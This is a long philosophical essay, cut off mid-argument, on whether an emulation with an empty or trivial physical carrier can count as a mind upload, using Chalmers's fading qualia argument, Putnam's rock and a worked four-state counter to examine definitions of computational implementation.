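# Can an emulation with no physical implementation count as an upload?

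## What makes an emulation an upload

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) describes three methods. In destructive uploading, technicians would freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices would each learn to simulate one neuron and then replace it, until no neurons remained. Nondestructive uploading would record the same information without damaging the brain. Nobody has uploaded a human being by any of these methods, and most philosophical writing on the subject is about what would follow if somebody did.

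Suppose a laboratory computer runs an emulation of a woman named Vera, and a second device reads the computer's memory and prints out what she is seeing and thinking. An engineer finds that he can simplify the computer if he makes the reading device more complex. He keeps doing this until the reading device contains the entire model of Vera's brain and computes every thought itself. By then he has replaced the computer with a clock and then with a brick, and the printout is still the same. Is the brick running Vera?

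If the reading device is a physical machine that actually runs, it may well be the emulation. But on a common account of what it is to run a program, a physical system runs a program if there is a suitable way of reading the system, and a way of reading is an abstract rule that nobody has to build. The rule still exists without the device, so the question of whether the brick is running Vera remains.

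An *emulation* is a process meant to reproduce the inner state changes of a mind as well as its outward behaviour, so a program that only imitates Vera's letters is not one. The *carrier* is the physical system whose states supposedly realise the mind. The *feature extractor*, also called a mapping, an interpretation, a decoder or a viewing program, is the function that reads mental or computational states off the carrier's states. *Implementation* is the relation a physical system must bear to an abstract computation in order to be running it. An *upload* is an emulation of a particular person's mind that has experiences and continues or reproduces that person. This definition is stricter than that of Chalmers, who calls the product of the procedure an upload before asking whether it is conscious. There is no established name for cases like Vera's brick, but they can be described as "empty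 implementations", in which the feature extractor does all the computing and the carrier contributes nothing or is absent.

### Why a running emulation might have experiences

Most people who expect a running emulation to have experiences are functionalists of some kind. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning its causes, its effects, and its interactions with other states. Computational functionalism adds that these roles are computational, so running the right computation is enough for having the corresponding experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) traces both views to papers Hilary Putnam published in the 1960s, attributes much confusion to writers who conflate them, and calls the computational version "probably the dominant view amongst computer scientists".

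According to Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, Putnam's inspiration for functionalism was the fact that very different computers can run the same program. The main physicalist rival at the time was type identity theory, which holds that pain is a certain kind of activity in a certain kind of neural circuit. This theory has trouble with animals such as octopuses, which are unlikely to have the circuits that underlie human pain. It seems rash to conclude from this alone that they feel none. Functionalists avoid the problem by looking at how a system is organised rather than what it is made of. Chalmers adds that nobody can explain how either silicon or neurons could be conscious, and he knows of no principled difference that would favour neurons.

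Chalmers argues that a simulation keeps some properties of what it simulates and loses others. He is replying to the familiar objection that a simulated brain makes nothing conscious, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. A simulation loses wetness because wetness depends on what a thing is made of, but a simulated computer really is a computer because being a computer depends only on organisation. If consciousness also depends only on organisation, a good enough simulation of a conscious system is conscious. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) defends only this conditional claim, and holds that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must explain which relevant structure the simulation lacks.

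### The gradual-replacement argument

The best-known argument that consciousness depends on causal organisation is the "fading qualia" argument (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). Earlier philosophers had imagined replacing neurons one at a time, and Chalmers (1995) turned the idea into a reductio in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He assumes that there could be a silicon duplicate of himself, called Robot, with the same causal organisation down to single neurons but no experience. He then imagines a series of cases between himself and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron, taking in the same signals and producing the same responses. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and so on until nothing biological is left. Because the organisation never changes, behaviour doesn't either. Everyone in the series watches the same basketball game and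 exclaims at the same bright red and yellow uniforms.

The system at one end of the series has vivid experience, and Robot, at the other end, is assumed to have none. Experience must therefore either vanish at a single step or fade gradually. If it vanishes at a single step, replacing one neuron, or perhaps a few molecules, eliminates an entire field of experience, a discontinuity unlike any in the known laws of nature. If it fades, a person near the middle of the series, Joe, sees a tepid pink but sincerely judges that he sees bright red. Joe is rational and his cognitive machinery works normally, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds both outcomes much harder to believe than the alternative, which is that experience stays the same throughout the series and Robot has it too. He offers this as a plausibility argument and says that proof is not possible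 in this area.

The main objection concerns Joe's testimony. *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, a 2024 blog post, starts from the people the argument has to persuade, who doubt that Robot is conscious and so already refuse to take its reports of vivid experience at face value. Joe's reports come from the same organisation as Robot's, so the post argues that these doubters have no reason to trust them either. The post also gives a simple reason why Joe might be wrong. If introspection works by something like one part of the brain querying another, a silicon visual area will return the same signal whether or not any experience accompanies it, so we should expect Joe to make this mistake.

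Mogensen (2025) thinks the Fading Qualia Argument is perhaps the strongest argument available for the view that material doesn't matter, but raises another objection to it in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but determinate that he has no other, so he never sees tepid pink. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold a speck at a time. At some point it is unclear whether a bronze statue stands on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze statue of somebody else there. He admits that his objection depends on two controversial assumptions, that consciousness can have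 borderline cases and that the conscious whole comes before its parts.

Both replies seem to show that a determined opponent can still reject the replacement argument. They don't show that silicon lacks experience, and the blogger shares Chalmers's conclusion. The argument seems to make it awkward, though not absurd, to deny that a well-made emulation has experience.

In Chalmers's fading qualia argument, each chip takes over the work of the neuron it replaces. He is willing to extend the argument to a crowd of tiny people standing in for neurons, or even to one person updating marks on paper, but only if the causal organisation survives. Vera's engineer violates that condition as soon as he starts moving work out of the computer and into the reading device. The two machines together may still have Vera's organisation, but the brick alone does not seem to, so someone who accepts every step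 of the argument has so far no reason to think the brick conscious.

### Having experiences and being Vera

An emulation of Vera could have no experiences, or it could have experiences and not be Vera. Chalmers separates the questions "will it be conscious?" and "will it be me?", and argues that a good answer to the first leaves the second open. A molecule-for-molecule twin of Chalmers would have the same organisation and the same kinds of experience, but would be a different person, since one could be killed while the other lived. So personal identity must depend on more than organisation, even if consciousness depends on organisation alone.

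Chalmers's main case involves a man named Dave, whom technicians upload without harming his brain. This leaves two conscious beings, and it is natural to say that the biological one, BioDave, is Dave and the digital one, DigiDave, is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could make him Dave. On the closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, so DigiDave would be Dave if BioDave no longer existed. Many will dislike that whether DigiDave is Dave then depends on what has happened to somebody else. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people can survive destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before trying it.

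*Everything and More*, a paper on the prospects of whole brain emulation, makes the same division. It distinguishes whether a brain's wiring diagram would be enough for a personality, an intelligence and conscious experience from whether it would also be enough to preserve the person whose brain it was. An emulation could then succeed for some purposes without preserving anyone.

The definition of an upload is deliberately worded "continues or reproduces" to leave the dispute about Dave open. Someone who thinks DigiDave is a new person with Dave's memories can still grant that he reproduces Dave. For the brick, experience is the more pressing question, because if the brick has none, there is nobody whose identity could be in question. But the brick would also have a problem with identity. Psychological theories of survival, the ones most favorable to uploading, usually require later mental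 states to be causally connected to earlier ones, and nothing about a brick at noon causes the thought that a clever interpretation assigns to it a minute later.

### A definition of implementation

To decide whether the brick has experiences, a computational functionalist must first decide whether it runs the computation, and that requires a theory of implementation. Shiller says more generally that a system might have the right organisation for consciousness on some loose reading but implement it in the wrong way.

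In the abstract, a mind-model has a set of states S, a start state s0, and an update rule d. If the model is in state s and input i arrives, its next state is d(s, i). An input is anything that reaches the mind from outside, such as a flash of light. This description omits outputs for simplicity.

The carrier has a set of physical states P, and its dynamics T are whatever the laws of physics make it do: from physical state p, on input i, it goes to T(p, i). The feature extractor f takes each physical state in P to a state in S. The usual demand is that, for every p and every i,

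f(T(p, i)) = d(f(p), i)

On the left side of the formula, the carrier takes one step, and f then maps its new state to a model state. On the right, f first maps the carrier's current state to a model state, and the model's rule then takes the step. Implementation requires both sides to give the same model state. If the carrier also starts in a state p0 with f(p0) = s0, each step preserves the match, so f maps the carrier's state to the model's state throughout the run, however many inputs follow.

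Several physical states may count as the same state of the model. A computer's memory cell, for example, stores a 1 at any of a range of voltages, and f maps them all to the same model state. As the formula stands, f depends only on p, so it cannot depend on the time or on earlier inputs unless the carrier's present state records them.

The formula simplifies a definition that Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, gives for machines with finitely many states. His version maps inputs and outputs as well as internal states. It also requires that being in the right state and receiving the right input *reliably cause* the carrier to enter the next state, which the equation leaves out. Kanai and Ma similarly require the match to hold across the whole range of inputs and disturbances for which the computation has a rule, because otherwise someone could find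 a correspondence in a single recorded run after the fact. They also think consciousness takes more than implementation. Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, calls the mapping approach influential but offers a rival, on which a system implements a model if and only if the model accurately describes it. He also asks for reliable transitions between states.

The formula doesn't limit how complicated f may be or how anyone arrives at it. Triviality arguments exploit this gap. As *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) puts the worry, any physical system maps onto any computation if we can choose the mapping freely.

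### A counter with four states

A very small machine makes all this possible to check by hand. It has states 0, 1, 2 and 3. On input 1 it moves up by one, going from 3 back round to 0, and on input 0 it stays where it is. Its whole update rule fits in a table with eight entries:

| Present state | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
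| 3 | 3 | 0 |

Starting from 0, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 take it through the states 0, 1, 1, 2, 3.

Suppose the carrier is a wheel with eight stops, numbered 0 to 7, which turns by one stop on input 1 and stays still on input 0. Let f give the remainder when the stop number is divided by 4, so that stops 2 and 6 both correspond to state 2. The wheel passes all sixteen checks, one for each combination of stop and input. This includes the check for stop 7 on input 1, where the wheel turns to stop 0. Under f, that is a move from state 3 to state 0, which matches the counter's table.

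A wheel with six stops fails the condition. Under the same f, stop 5 reads as state 1, so on input 1 the counter should go to 2, but the wheel turns to stop 0, which reads as 0. No other f would work, because six inputs of 1 return the wheel to its starting stop but leave the counter two places past its starting state, and f cannot give one stop two different readings. So the condition excludes some carriers, whatever extractor is used. But a test using only the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 from stop 0 would not reveal the six-stop wheel's failure.

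Nobody supposes that a counter with four states thinks or feels anything, and its computation lacks whatever a computation needs for experience. The counter stands in for a mind only on the question of implementation, because the same formula applies to its eight table entries and to the far longer table that would describe Vera's brain.

### Six cases

The cases that need judging run from an ordinary computer to no object at all. Each has a version for the counter.

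1. A running emulation. The carrier changes state as the inputs arrive and follows the update rule, as the eight-stop wheel does.
2. A stored recording played back. Someone writes down 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 during a real run and later draws the strip past a window. The states appear in the right order, but the strip would show the same numbers whatever inputs came.
3. A clock read by a feature extractor. The carrier only ticks. The extractor assigns 0 to the starting time, 1 to the first and second ticks, 2 to the third and 3 to the fourth.
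4. An idle object read by an extractor that also receives the input history. The carrier is a stone. Given the list 1, 0, 1, 1, the extractor works out the answer 3 and attributes it to the stone. This already stretches the formula, in which f sees nothing but p.
5. An encrypted emulation whose key is lost. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so a machine could step through the counter's states, or Vera's, in scrambled form. A correct way of reading the machine exists, but with the key gone nobody can feasibly find it. *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* credits the thought experiment to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist.
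6. Nothing physical at all. No wheel turns and nobody consults the table. It is still true, as a matter of arithmetic, that the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 lead from 0 to 3, and some philosophical views on experience would allow that the corresponding truth about Vera's brain is enough.

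## How the physical system can be emptied while the definition still holds

The engineer starts with an ordinary computer running Vera's emulation and reaches the last of those cases, where nothing physical is left, in three steps. He replaces the computer with an object that merely changes over time, replaces that with an object that doesn't change at all, and then removes the object. Hilary Putnam published an argument for the first step in 1988. The arguments for the other two are simple ones worked out here using the four-state counter. They are not results from the literature, although some published arguments come close to parts of them.

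### Putnam's rock

By 1988 Putnam had turned against the functionalism of his earlier papers. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, he offered a proof that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock, and a finite automaton is an abstract machine with finitely many states. Chalmers (1996) examines the proof in detail in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

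Putnam's example uses a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a machine without inputs that alternates between two states, A and B. To run this machine for seven one-minute stages, the rock has to go through the sequence ABABABA. Putnam groups every exact physical state the rock passes through into seven sets, one for each minute. He lets the extractor read any state from the first, third, fifth or seventh set as A, and any state from the other three sets as B. Under this reading, the rock goes through ABABABA. The same method works for any other machine without inputs, because you can work out the machine's sequence in advance and assign its states to the sets in order.

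The proof requires that the rock never return to exactly the same state. If the rock were in the same state at 12:00:30 and 12:01:30, the extractor would have to map that state to both A and B. Putnam argues that ordinary objects never repeat a state because electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from natural clocks constantly reaches them. Chalmers suspects that signals from several sources could sometimes cancel out, but he accepts the assumption because a proof that covered only non-repeating systems would be troubling enough. He also points out that the extractor depends only on the rock's state, as the definition requires, although it is commonly misread as changing from minute to minute. Putnam uses the time only to specify which states belong in which set.

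Putnam also tries to show that being in an A state causes the rock to enter a B state. He assumes that physical change is continuous, and argues that a mathematically omniscient being could work out the rest of the run from the rock's state and everything acting on the rock from outside. Chalmers objects that this being uses information about what reaches the rock during the next minute, although the A state alone was supposed to determine what came next. Slightly different surroundings might have sent the rock into some other state. The objection seems right, and it means that Putnam shows only that the sequence occurred, not that the rock reliably produces it. But the functionalist still has a problem, because a good clock does move reliably from each tick to the next.

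### A clock read as the counter

On the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the extractor reads the earlier clock's ticks as 0, 1, 1, 2, 3. The table compares these values with the ones the counter's rule requires.

| Tick | Reading | Reading at the next tick | Counter's next state on input 0 | Counter's next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
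| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The clock's next reading is right for all four inputs that occurred and wrong for all four that did not. No other extractor would pass all eight checks, because the clock moves to the same tick on either input, while the counter always goes to different states on 0 and on 1. At least one of the two checks at each tick must therefore fail.

The clock therefore satisfies only a weaker version of the formula, one that covers a single run. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) likewise claims only that every open system, over a finite period, implements the *trace* of a machine, meaning the sequence of states the machine goes through as it executes a program. It is disputed whether a trace could be enough for experience.

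One can recover the full formula by building the inputs into the machine. For example, a new machine could have five states: "step 0, count 0", "step 1, count 1", "step 2, count 1", "step 3, count 2" and "step 4, count 3". Each leads to the next, and the last leads to itself. A clock that stops at tick 4 passes every check for this machine, since only one thing can happen at each tick. A clock can also pass every check for Vera if somebody fixes in advance everything that will reach her senses over the next hour and treats her and those inputs as one machine. Chalmers shows that adding a dial to the clock also covers states that the run never visits.

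Putnam admitted that a rock could not implement every machine with inputs and outputs, because it doesn't have the right ones. He claimed only that any system which gives the right outputs for its inputs realises every machine with that pattern of behaviour. Chalmers gives the example of one machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. On Putnam's claim, anything that realises the first also realises the second. Putnam concluded that functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of how one is disposed to behave. A program that perfectly imitated Vera's letters would then be as good as an emulation of her. Chalmers replies that Putnam's argument again covers only the inputs that actually arrive.

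### Hinckfuss's pail and Searle's wall

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces an earlier version of the argument to the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss. His example was a pail of water in the sun, full of convection currents, bacteria and colliding molecules. Hinckfuss wondered whether all this activity might happen to match a human being's program for a short time. The philosopher John Searle wrote in the early 1990s that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules has the same structure as the program. He thought a big enough wall would be running any program at all.

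These claims differ in strength. Hinckfuss raises only a possibility, which depends on chance and might last only a moment. Searle makes a general claim about large and complicated objects, but he gives no method for finding the pattern, and Chalmers calls Searle's argument much less detailed than Putnam's. Putnam's claim covers every ordinary open system, however small, and he gives a method for constructing the mapping. Searle concludes that computation is not part of physics and that an observer has to assign it, while Putnam argues against functionalism about the mind.

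Putnam's recipe requires only that the rock be in a different state at each moment, not the activity that impressed Hinckfuss and Searle. In *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, Manheim (2024) replaces the rock with a list of consecutive integers. If step 1 of a program corresponds to the number 1, step 2 to the number 2, and so on, the list "implements" the program as well as the rock does. Manheim thinks this refutes the rock argument, since nobody thinks that a list of integers is computing anything.

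### A carrier with one state

The rock is in effect only a clock, and the extractor supplies what the machine should be doing at each moment. If the extractor had its own clock, the rock would not need to change at all.

So let the carrier be a stone with a single state p, which stays the same whatever the input. A real stone has many microscopic states, but an extractor can treat them all alike. Since f takes only p, f(p) is some fixed state s of the counter, and the formula reduces to

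s = d(s, i) for every input i

An idle carrier can implement only a machine stuck in a state that no input could alter. The counter has no such state, because input 1 always moves it to a different one. The stone therefore cannot implement the counter, whichever of the four states the extractor assigns to the stone. Chalmers remarks that every physical system implements a trivial machine with one state, and this includes an idle stone. But the stone could not match Vera's states, which change whenever she sees or hears something new.

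To keep up with the counter, the extractor needs to take in something else that changes. One option is the time. The extractor is then a list of answers for one run (0 at the start, 1 after the first step, and so on), and it has the same weakness as the clock. A more powerful option is the input history, h, which is the list of all the inputs so far. Write g(p, h) for an extractor that takes both the stone's state and the history, and write hi for the history h followed by one more input i. The matching condition becomes

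g(T(p, i), hi) = d(g(p, h), i)

together with the requirement that g gives the start state when the history is empty.

These conditions determine g completely. For the empty history its value is 0. For the history 1 its value must be d(0, 1), which is 1. For the history 1, 0 it must be d(1, 0), which is also 1, and the next two inputs take it to 2 and then to 3. Every longer history extends a shorter one in the same way, so g must always give the state that the counter's rule would have reached. The condition now holds for every possible sequence of inputs, including those that never occurred, which was not true of the clock. But p is the same throughout and could be removed from g without changing any of its values, so the extractor is computing d and the result is only assigned to the stone.

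The extractor need not compute d one step at a time. For the counter, g can count the 1s in the history and take the remainder after dividing by 4. A comparable shortcut seems much less likely to exist for an hour of Vera's thoughts.

In a short LessWrong post, Petroncini argues that this dependence on the inputs separates Putnam's rock from a real computer. A processor's mapping from voltages to bits is fixed before anyone runs a program and stays the same whichever program they run. But to say what a microscopic state of the rock stands for, one must already know which input led to it. This is a real difference in how people arrive at the two mappings, and it gives a functionalist some reason to forbid extractors that take anything besides the carrier's present state, as the original formula already does.

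That rule is not enough. Suppose somebody scratches each input onto the stone as it arrives. The carrier's state now includes the history, so f can read it from there, and the original formula holds for every state and every input as long as there is room for more scratches. Chalmers describes such carriers as having an "input memory" and admits that the formula for simple finite automata cannot exclude them. The stone meets the unweakened definition, even though it only records the inputs and the extractor still does all the counting.

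The definition seems to hold even if nobody works out the mapping, because it requires only that a function f exist. Manheim argues that mapping a rock's states onto a computation requires someone to perform the computation elsewhere, so it is misleading to place the computation in the rock. A commenter on the post objected that the mapping only has to be possible in principle, since a brain is conscious before anyone has mapped its states onto a computation. Manheim's complaint could still be the basis for a better definition, one that limits how much of the computation f may perform. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raises the same issue with a waterfall that supposedly plays chess.

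### No carrier at all

If we take the stone away, the set of physical states, P, is empty. There is exactly one function from the empty set to the counter's states, the one that assigns nothing to anything, and it can serve as f. The formula has to hold for every p and every i. A statement about everything of a certain kind is *vacuously* true when there is nothing of that kind. "All the phones in this drawer are switched off" is true of an empty drawer, because any counterexample would have to be a phone in the drawer. Likewise, a counterexample to the formula would have to involve a physical state, and there are none. So the formula holds for the counter with no carrier. It also holds for Vera, for Vera in agony, and for any other model anyone could write down.

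Adding one clause to the definition reverses this verdict. Suppose the definition also requires that there be some physical state p0 in P for which f(p0) = s0. When P is empty, there is no such state, so the definition is not satisfied. Nothing else in the definition excludes the empty case, so on this approach, whether "nothing physical" can implement Vera depends entirely on whether the definition includes an existence clause.

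Chalmers adds a stronger clause of this sort for another reason. He requires the extractor to map physical states *onto* the model's states, so that every state of the model has at least one physical counterpart. Putnam's construction provides counterparts only for states that come up during the run. If the counter's inputs had been just 1, 0, 1, no tick would have read as 3, and on a loose reading, any condition the definition placed on ticks that read as 3 would have been met because there were none. Putnam's construction therefore relied partly on vacuous truth even with the rock present.

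The existence clause is reasonable because a run has to start somewhere. It won't persuade someone who thinks Vera's experiences need no carrier, but that person has rejected implementation as the test and doesn't need the vacuous formula.

The clause does not exclude the idle carrier. The stone satisfies it because g assigns s0 to the stone when the history is empty, and a grain of dust would satisfy it in the same way. If the missing clause were the only problem with the empty case, adding a grain of dust to an empty room would be enough to give Vera her experiences. The stone probably has the same problem as the empty case, and a definition that excludes only the empty case does not specify that problem.

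### What a computational functionalist can give up

The following three claims cannot all be true:

- Running the right computation is enough for having the corresponding experience.
- A physical system runs a computation whenever some extractor makes the formula hold and the system has a state that corresponds to the start state.
- A stone with scratches on it does not have Vera's experiences.

A computational functionalist has three options. They can deny the third claim and accept that experience is everywhere, deny the first and give up the idea that computation is sufficient, or amend the second by restricting the extractor or adding conditions on the carrier.

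Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, present the first of these outcomes as a reductio, which Bishop calls "Dancing with Pixies". If computational structure alone determines consciousness, and any physical system can implement any computation for a finite time under some interpretation, then rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy are all conscious. They add that a theory that doesn't distinguish conscious systems from rocks does not explain consciousness. Someone could accept the conclusion, and the roboticist Hans Moravec was willing to say something similar about a clock. But uploading would then be pointless, because any stone would already be running Vera, along with Vera in agony and countless people who never lived. A laboratory that charged her for an upload would provide nothing that the stone didn't, and switching the computer off would make no difference.

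Bishop and Nasuto themselves give up the claim that running a program is sufficient for consciousness. They hold that consciousness depends on the physical organisation of a living thing, whose chemical reactions produce and maintain the parts that carry them out. The stone is not a problem for their view, because they think a description that someone can impose on an object is no evidence of what the object experiences. They leave room for artificial consciousness in a machine with the right physical dynamics.

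Giving up sufficiency doesn't settle whether Vera's emulation has experiences while it is still running on an ordinary computer. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, classify the triviality problem as an objection to computational functionalism that does not directly rule out consciousness in digital machines. A computer might be conscious because of a non-computational property of its hardware. The fading qualia argument is also unaffected, because it doesn't involve an extractor. Anyone convinced by that argument has a reason to think that the definition of implementation is at fault, and to try to fix it before giving up the link between organisation and experience.

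Restricting the extractor is the most obvious repair. Putnam's A states have nothing in common except that the rock passed through them in the right minutes, so it is natural to say that the collection is not a genuine physical state. Chalmers doubts that anyone can make this precise. If having a mind is an objective matter, the line between natural and unnatural states would have to be objective too, and he sees no suitable line. Schiller is more hopeful, and in *The Swapping Constraint* proposes a limit on which physical states can count as realising the same computational state.

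Research on neural networks suggests what a restriction would have to achieve. Geiger and colleagues use a demanding definition of implementation, on which interventions on the network must have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. They first allow a "translation", which redescribes the network in different variables. They report a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues showing that, if any translation is allowed, every network that meets some modest conditions implements every algorithm for the task it performs. The conditions are roughly that the network gets the task right, is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and loses no information between layers. So implementation may still be trivial even if the definition requires more than a matching sequence of states.

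In practice, the gerrymandered translations were very hard to find, and Sutter and colleagues could not get even multi-layered reversible networks to learn them. Much simpler translations can be informative. In one network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, rotating the space of neuron activities was enough to reveal a sensible algorithm that compared the objects within each pair and then compared the two results.

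Although this seems to support restricting the extractor, Geiger and colleagues do not include the restriction in their definition. They are inclined to accept the permissive notion of implementation, and they favour simpler translations because those better explain a network and better predict what it will do on new inputs. That is sensible for studying networks, but it does not obviously help with Vera, since whether she is in pain should not depend on what a researcher would find useful to predict. A functionalist who restricts the extractor on grounds of simplicity needs a reason why its complexity affects experience and not just explanation.

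The alternative is to set stricter requirements for the physical system. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* proposes two conditions that any computational basis for consciousness must meet. First, merely renaming the system's variables must not change the relevant property. Second, the property must depend on variables that constrain one another, so that changing one alters how the others behave afterwards. A recording fails the second condition because altering one frame has no effect on the frames that follow. Kanai and Ma similarly argue that Putnam's mappings provide no lawful physical counterpart to an intervention on the model's variables.

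The scratched stone shows why the second condition must be about the carrier's own parts. Changing the first scratch from 1 to 0 lowers the extractor's answer for the history 1, 0, 1, 1 from 3 to 2, just as it would lower the counter's. The stone would therefore pass a test based only on the answers. But the change doesn't affect the other scratches or any made later.

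## Testing responses to inputs that never came

A clock would tick on in exactly the same way if somebody spoke to Vera unexpectedly, but a computer running her emulation would not. Functionalists who want to exclude clocks can appeal to this difference by adding a *counterfactual condition*, which requires the carrier to have the right response to every input in every state, including the ones that never come up. For every state s of the model and every input i:

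if the carrier were in any physical state that f maps to s, and it received i, it would move to a physical state that f maps to d(s, i)

If we read the original formula as covering only the states and inputs that occur during a run, it is vacuously true of anything that never receives an input. Koons and Pruss point out in *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?* that the moon would then count as a human-level mind that never gets to think about anything. Chalmers uses the term "strong conditionals" for conditionals that also cover states and inputs that never occur, and he compares them to laws of nature. If masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of some unusual circumstance, there would be no law of gravity.

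### The clock on a different run

The earlier extractor reads the clock's ticks as 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, which matches the counter's behavior on the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1. If the inputs had been 1, 1, 0, 0, the clock would have ticked as before, so the extractor would have given the same readings, and they would have been wrong.

| Tick | Clock's reading | Counter on 1, 0, 1, 1 | Counter on 1, 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
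| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

On the second run, the reading at tick 3 is right only by luck, because the clock went from 1 to 2 on an input of 0, which should have left the count unchanged. A new extractor could fit the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, but it would then be wrong for 1, 0, 1, 1. No extractor can make the clock right for more than one of the sixteen possible sequences of four inputs.

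The condition fits functionalism, on which a state's role includes what it would cause as well as what it does cause. Chalmers says that a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system. One objection is that a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed receives no inputs and still has a mind. Chalmers replies that stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex should count as the input. Such a person's brain would respond to that stimulation if it came.

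Putnam anticipated this kind of complaint. He replied that the truth of "if the rock had not been in state A, it would not have gone into state B" depends on which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and that this notion of similarity is too vague to explain anything. His reply doesn't seem to work against the condition stated here, which doesn't use the notion of similarity. The condition requires only that the carrier make the right move in all, or perhaps most, situations in which it is in the given state.

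### A clock with a dial

Chalmers shows that very simple objects can satisfy the condition, so it is a weaker repair than it first appears. He starts with machines that take no inputs.

Suppose a machine has four states: A leads to B, B leads back to A, C leads to D, and D leads to A. Starting from A, it alternates between A and B forever and never reaches C or D, so Putnam's construction gives C and D no physical counterparts. Chalmers adds a *dial*, which is any part of the system that stays in the position where somebody puts it. In the physical state [i, j], the clock is at tick i and the dial is at position j. The dial starts at position 1 and nobody touches it.

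We start with the actual run, in which the dial is at 1 and the extractor reads tick 1 as A, tick 2 as B, tick 3 as A, and so on. We then assign a state that the run missed, such as C, to [1, 2] and follow the machine's rule from there.

| Dial position | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 | Tick 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | B | A |
| 2 | C | D | A | B | A |

If any states were still missing, we could start a third row with one of them, and continue until none were left. Every strong conditional now holds. From [i, j] the system always moves to [i + 1, j], whatever happens around it, and we chose the readings so that this move always follows the machine's rule. If someone had turned the dial to 2 beforehand, the system would have been in C and would have gone to D. The last tick would have no successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never stops.

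Dials are even easier to find than clocks, since marks on a rock will do. Anything containing a reliable clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that these automata are the wrong way to describe a mind. Their states can only follow a fixed order until they loop, whereas what Vera does next depends on what happens to her.

### A record of every input

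The clock and dial fail the condition once it includes inputs, because they would do the same thing whatever input arrived. But an object that records its inputs, like the scratched stone, can satisfy the condition, and Chalmers's proof shows how far this method extends.

The object's physical state is [j, i1, ..., in], where j is the dial position and i1, ..., in are the inputs so far. When an input arrives, the object adds it to the end of the list and does nothing else. The state [1], with an empty list, represents the model's start state, and each longer list represents the state the model would reach on those inputs. If the model has a state that can't be reached from the start, [2] represents that state, and a second family of lists builds from there. Two different histories never produce the same physical state, so the extractor avoids the conflict that made the clock fail, where one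 physical state had to represent two model states.

The counter doesn't need the dial, because inputs alone can take it from 0 to any of its states. There are 2,047 possible lists of up to ten inputs, including the empty list. The extractor maps 528 of them to state 0, 528 to state 1, 496 to state 2 and 495 to state 3. Each of the 1,023 lists with fewer than ten inputs can continue in two ways, so there are 2,046 transitions to check, and the scratched stone passes them all. With 300 inputs there are more possible lists than atoms in the observable universe, but the stone needs only 300 scratches because it has to hold only one list.

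If an automaton has outputs, an object that implements it must also produce the right output for each input. Under this rule, a machine that always outputs 0 implements one that tests for primes before outputting 0, provided that the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive but thinks we have to accept it. Likewise, two people who would behave alike in every situation implement the same automata of this simple kind if each carries a dial and a video camera that records what happens. A functionalist who defines the mind by such automata would have to say that their minds are the same, however different their brains are.

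The counterfactual condition alone is not enough to distinguish a mind from a detailed record. Chalmers considers requiring the record to be causally relevant to what the system does, but he isn't sure this would work and turns instead to *combinatorial-state automata*, whose states have separate parts.

### Olympia

Other critics think the condition demands too much. The best-known argument for this is by Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*. He sets out to show that the following three claims are inconsistent:

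- Running the right program on the right data is enough for having a particular experience, such as a toothache.
- Nothing has the experience unless it is performing some non-trivial computation.
- Experience during a period depends only on physical activity during that period, so an inert object that has no causal contact with a system cannot change what the system experiences.

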